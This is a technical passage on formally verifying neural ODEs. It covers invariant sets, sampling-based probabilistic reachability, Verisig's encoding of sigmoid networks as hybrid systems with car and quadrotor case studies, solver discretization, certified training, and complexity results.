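Some properties can be verified without integrating the ODE. In the one-dimensional example, g(1) is about −0.62 and g(−1) is about 0.62, so a state that reaches either end of [−1, 1] moves back inside. The interval is therefore invariant, meaning that a state that starts in it never leaves. *FI-ODE* uses this kind of argument to train neural ODEs and certify that their states stay in a chosen region.

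### Statistical guarantees

*On The Verification of Neural ODEs with Stochastic Guarantees* (2020) presents a method that follows solutions from randomly chosen starting points and computes a region that contains all reachable states with a chosen probability, such as 99%, rather than with certainty. GoTube is a later implementation of this approach.

This does not prove that the property holds. The sampled points may all miss a small set of inputs that leads to a violation, and the user can't tell from the result whether they have. The guarantee also takes a lot of computation in high dimensions, because the paper's limit on the number of iterations contains a ratio raised to the power 2n for n state variables.

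### Writing a sigmoid network as differential equations

Verisig, the tool of Ivanov and colleagues, goes in the opposite direction and turns an ordinary sigmoid network into differential equations. The sigmoid satisfies σ′ = σ(1 − σ). For a neuron with pre-activation x, let s(t) = σ(t·x). Then

s′ = x·s·(1 − s), with s(0) = ½ and s(1) = σ(x)

so following this equation for one unit of time gives the neuron's output. For tanh the equation is s′ = x·(1 − s²) with s(0) = 0. In the running example, u′ = 2x·(1 − u²) and v′ = x·(1 − v²), both starting at 0, give u − v = tanh(2x) − tanh(x) at time 1.

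Each hidden layer becomes one mode of a hybrid system. At time 1 the system computes the weighted sums for the next layer, resets the clock and the neurons' starting values, and switches mode. The encoding is exact, but Ivanov and colleagues compute the reachable set with Flow*, which only encloses the solutions. They also tried dReach, which offers δ-decisions but handled far fewer variables.

Because the network is now a hybrid system, the same tool can analyse it together with the physical system it controls. Ivanov and colleagues tested this on a controller with two layers of 16 sigmoids that drives an underpowered car up a hill. They tried to prove a reward of at least 90 from every starting position between −0.6 and −0.4. They divided this range into 13 parts and proved the bound for 12 of them, in 8 to 24 minutes each. The remaining part, from −0.6 to −0.59, contained a real counterexample,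 with a reward of 88 from −0.6.

The second controller had two layers of 20 tanh neurons and steered a simulated quadrotor. Verisig proved that the quadrotor stays within 0.32 metres of its planned path for 30 steps, from starting positions up to 5 centimetres off in each horizontal direction. Each of the proof's 16 parts took between 11 and 59 minutes.

Ivanov and colleagues also compared Verisig with a mixed-integer encoding that used about 100 linear pieces per sigmoid. The mixed-integer solver was faster on small networks and on networks with few layers, but its time grew exponentially with depth, while Verisig's grew linearly. They observed no large approximation errors but did not prove a bound on them.

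### The exact solution and the solver that runs

A deployed neural ODE uses a numerical solver, so its output differs from z(T). Euler's method, the simplest, replaces z with z + h·g(z) at each step of size h. For z′ = −z + ½·tanh(z) with z(0) = 1, the exact solution at time 1 is about 0.561. Euler's method gives 0.550 with ten steps and 0.381 with one. A lower bound of 0.555 on the output therefore holds for the exact solution but not for the ten-step program.

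The exact solution matters if the equation describes a physical system, but only the solver's output matters for a classifier. A solver with a fixed number of Euler steps is an unrolled recurrent network with one copy of g per step, so a complete verifier can decide every query about it if g uses only ReLU.

A verifier can transfer proofs between an ordinary network and a neural ODE if it knows a limit ε on their difference. Sayed says in the AIhub interview that a proof for the ordinary network also holds for the neural ODE if the margin is larger than ε. For the one-step solver above, ε would have to be at least 0.18.

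Many solvers choose each step size based on the estimated error, so the step sizes depend on the input. A small change to the input can then change the whole sequence of steps, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the integration time T. Zeqiri, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs*, allow only certain step sizes and combine the possible sequences in a graph. The running time then grows as about T²·log²T instead of exponentially in T, and linearly instead of exponentially in the dimension.

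Bournez and colleagues transfer their hardness results for iterated networks to discretized neural ODEs with five state variables. The complexity again ranges from NP-complete, when the number of steps has a limit written in unary, to undecidable, when it has no limit. In their construction, g changes from one time interval to the next, and a splitting method handles the linear part and the activation in turn.

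The printed proof seems to have a gap. It treats each part of a step as the exact solution of a differential equation. Exact solutions never merge two different states, but a Turing machine does, for example when it overwrites a bit. Using an Euler step for each part avoids the problem. With step size h = 1, an Euler step for z′ = Wz + b − z gives exactly Wz + b, and one for z′ = ReLU(z) − z gives exactly ReLU(z).

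None of this applies to the exact solution, because the solver's output can be far from it with steps of size 1. Other work has shown that exact solutions can simulate a Turing machine if g is a suitable polynomial. Bournez and colleagues leave open whether they can when g is continuous and piecewise-linear, as in a ReLU network.
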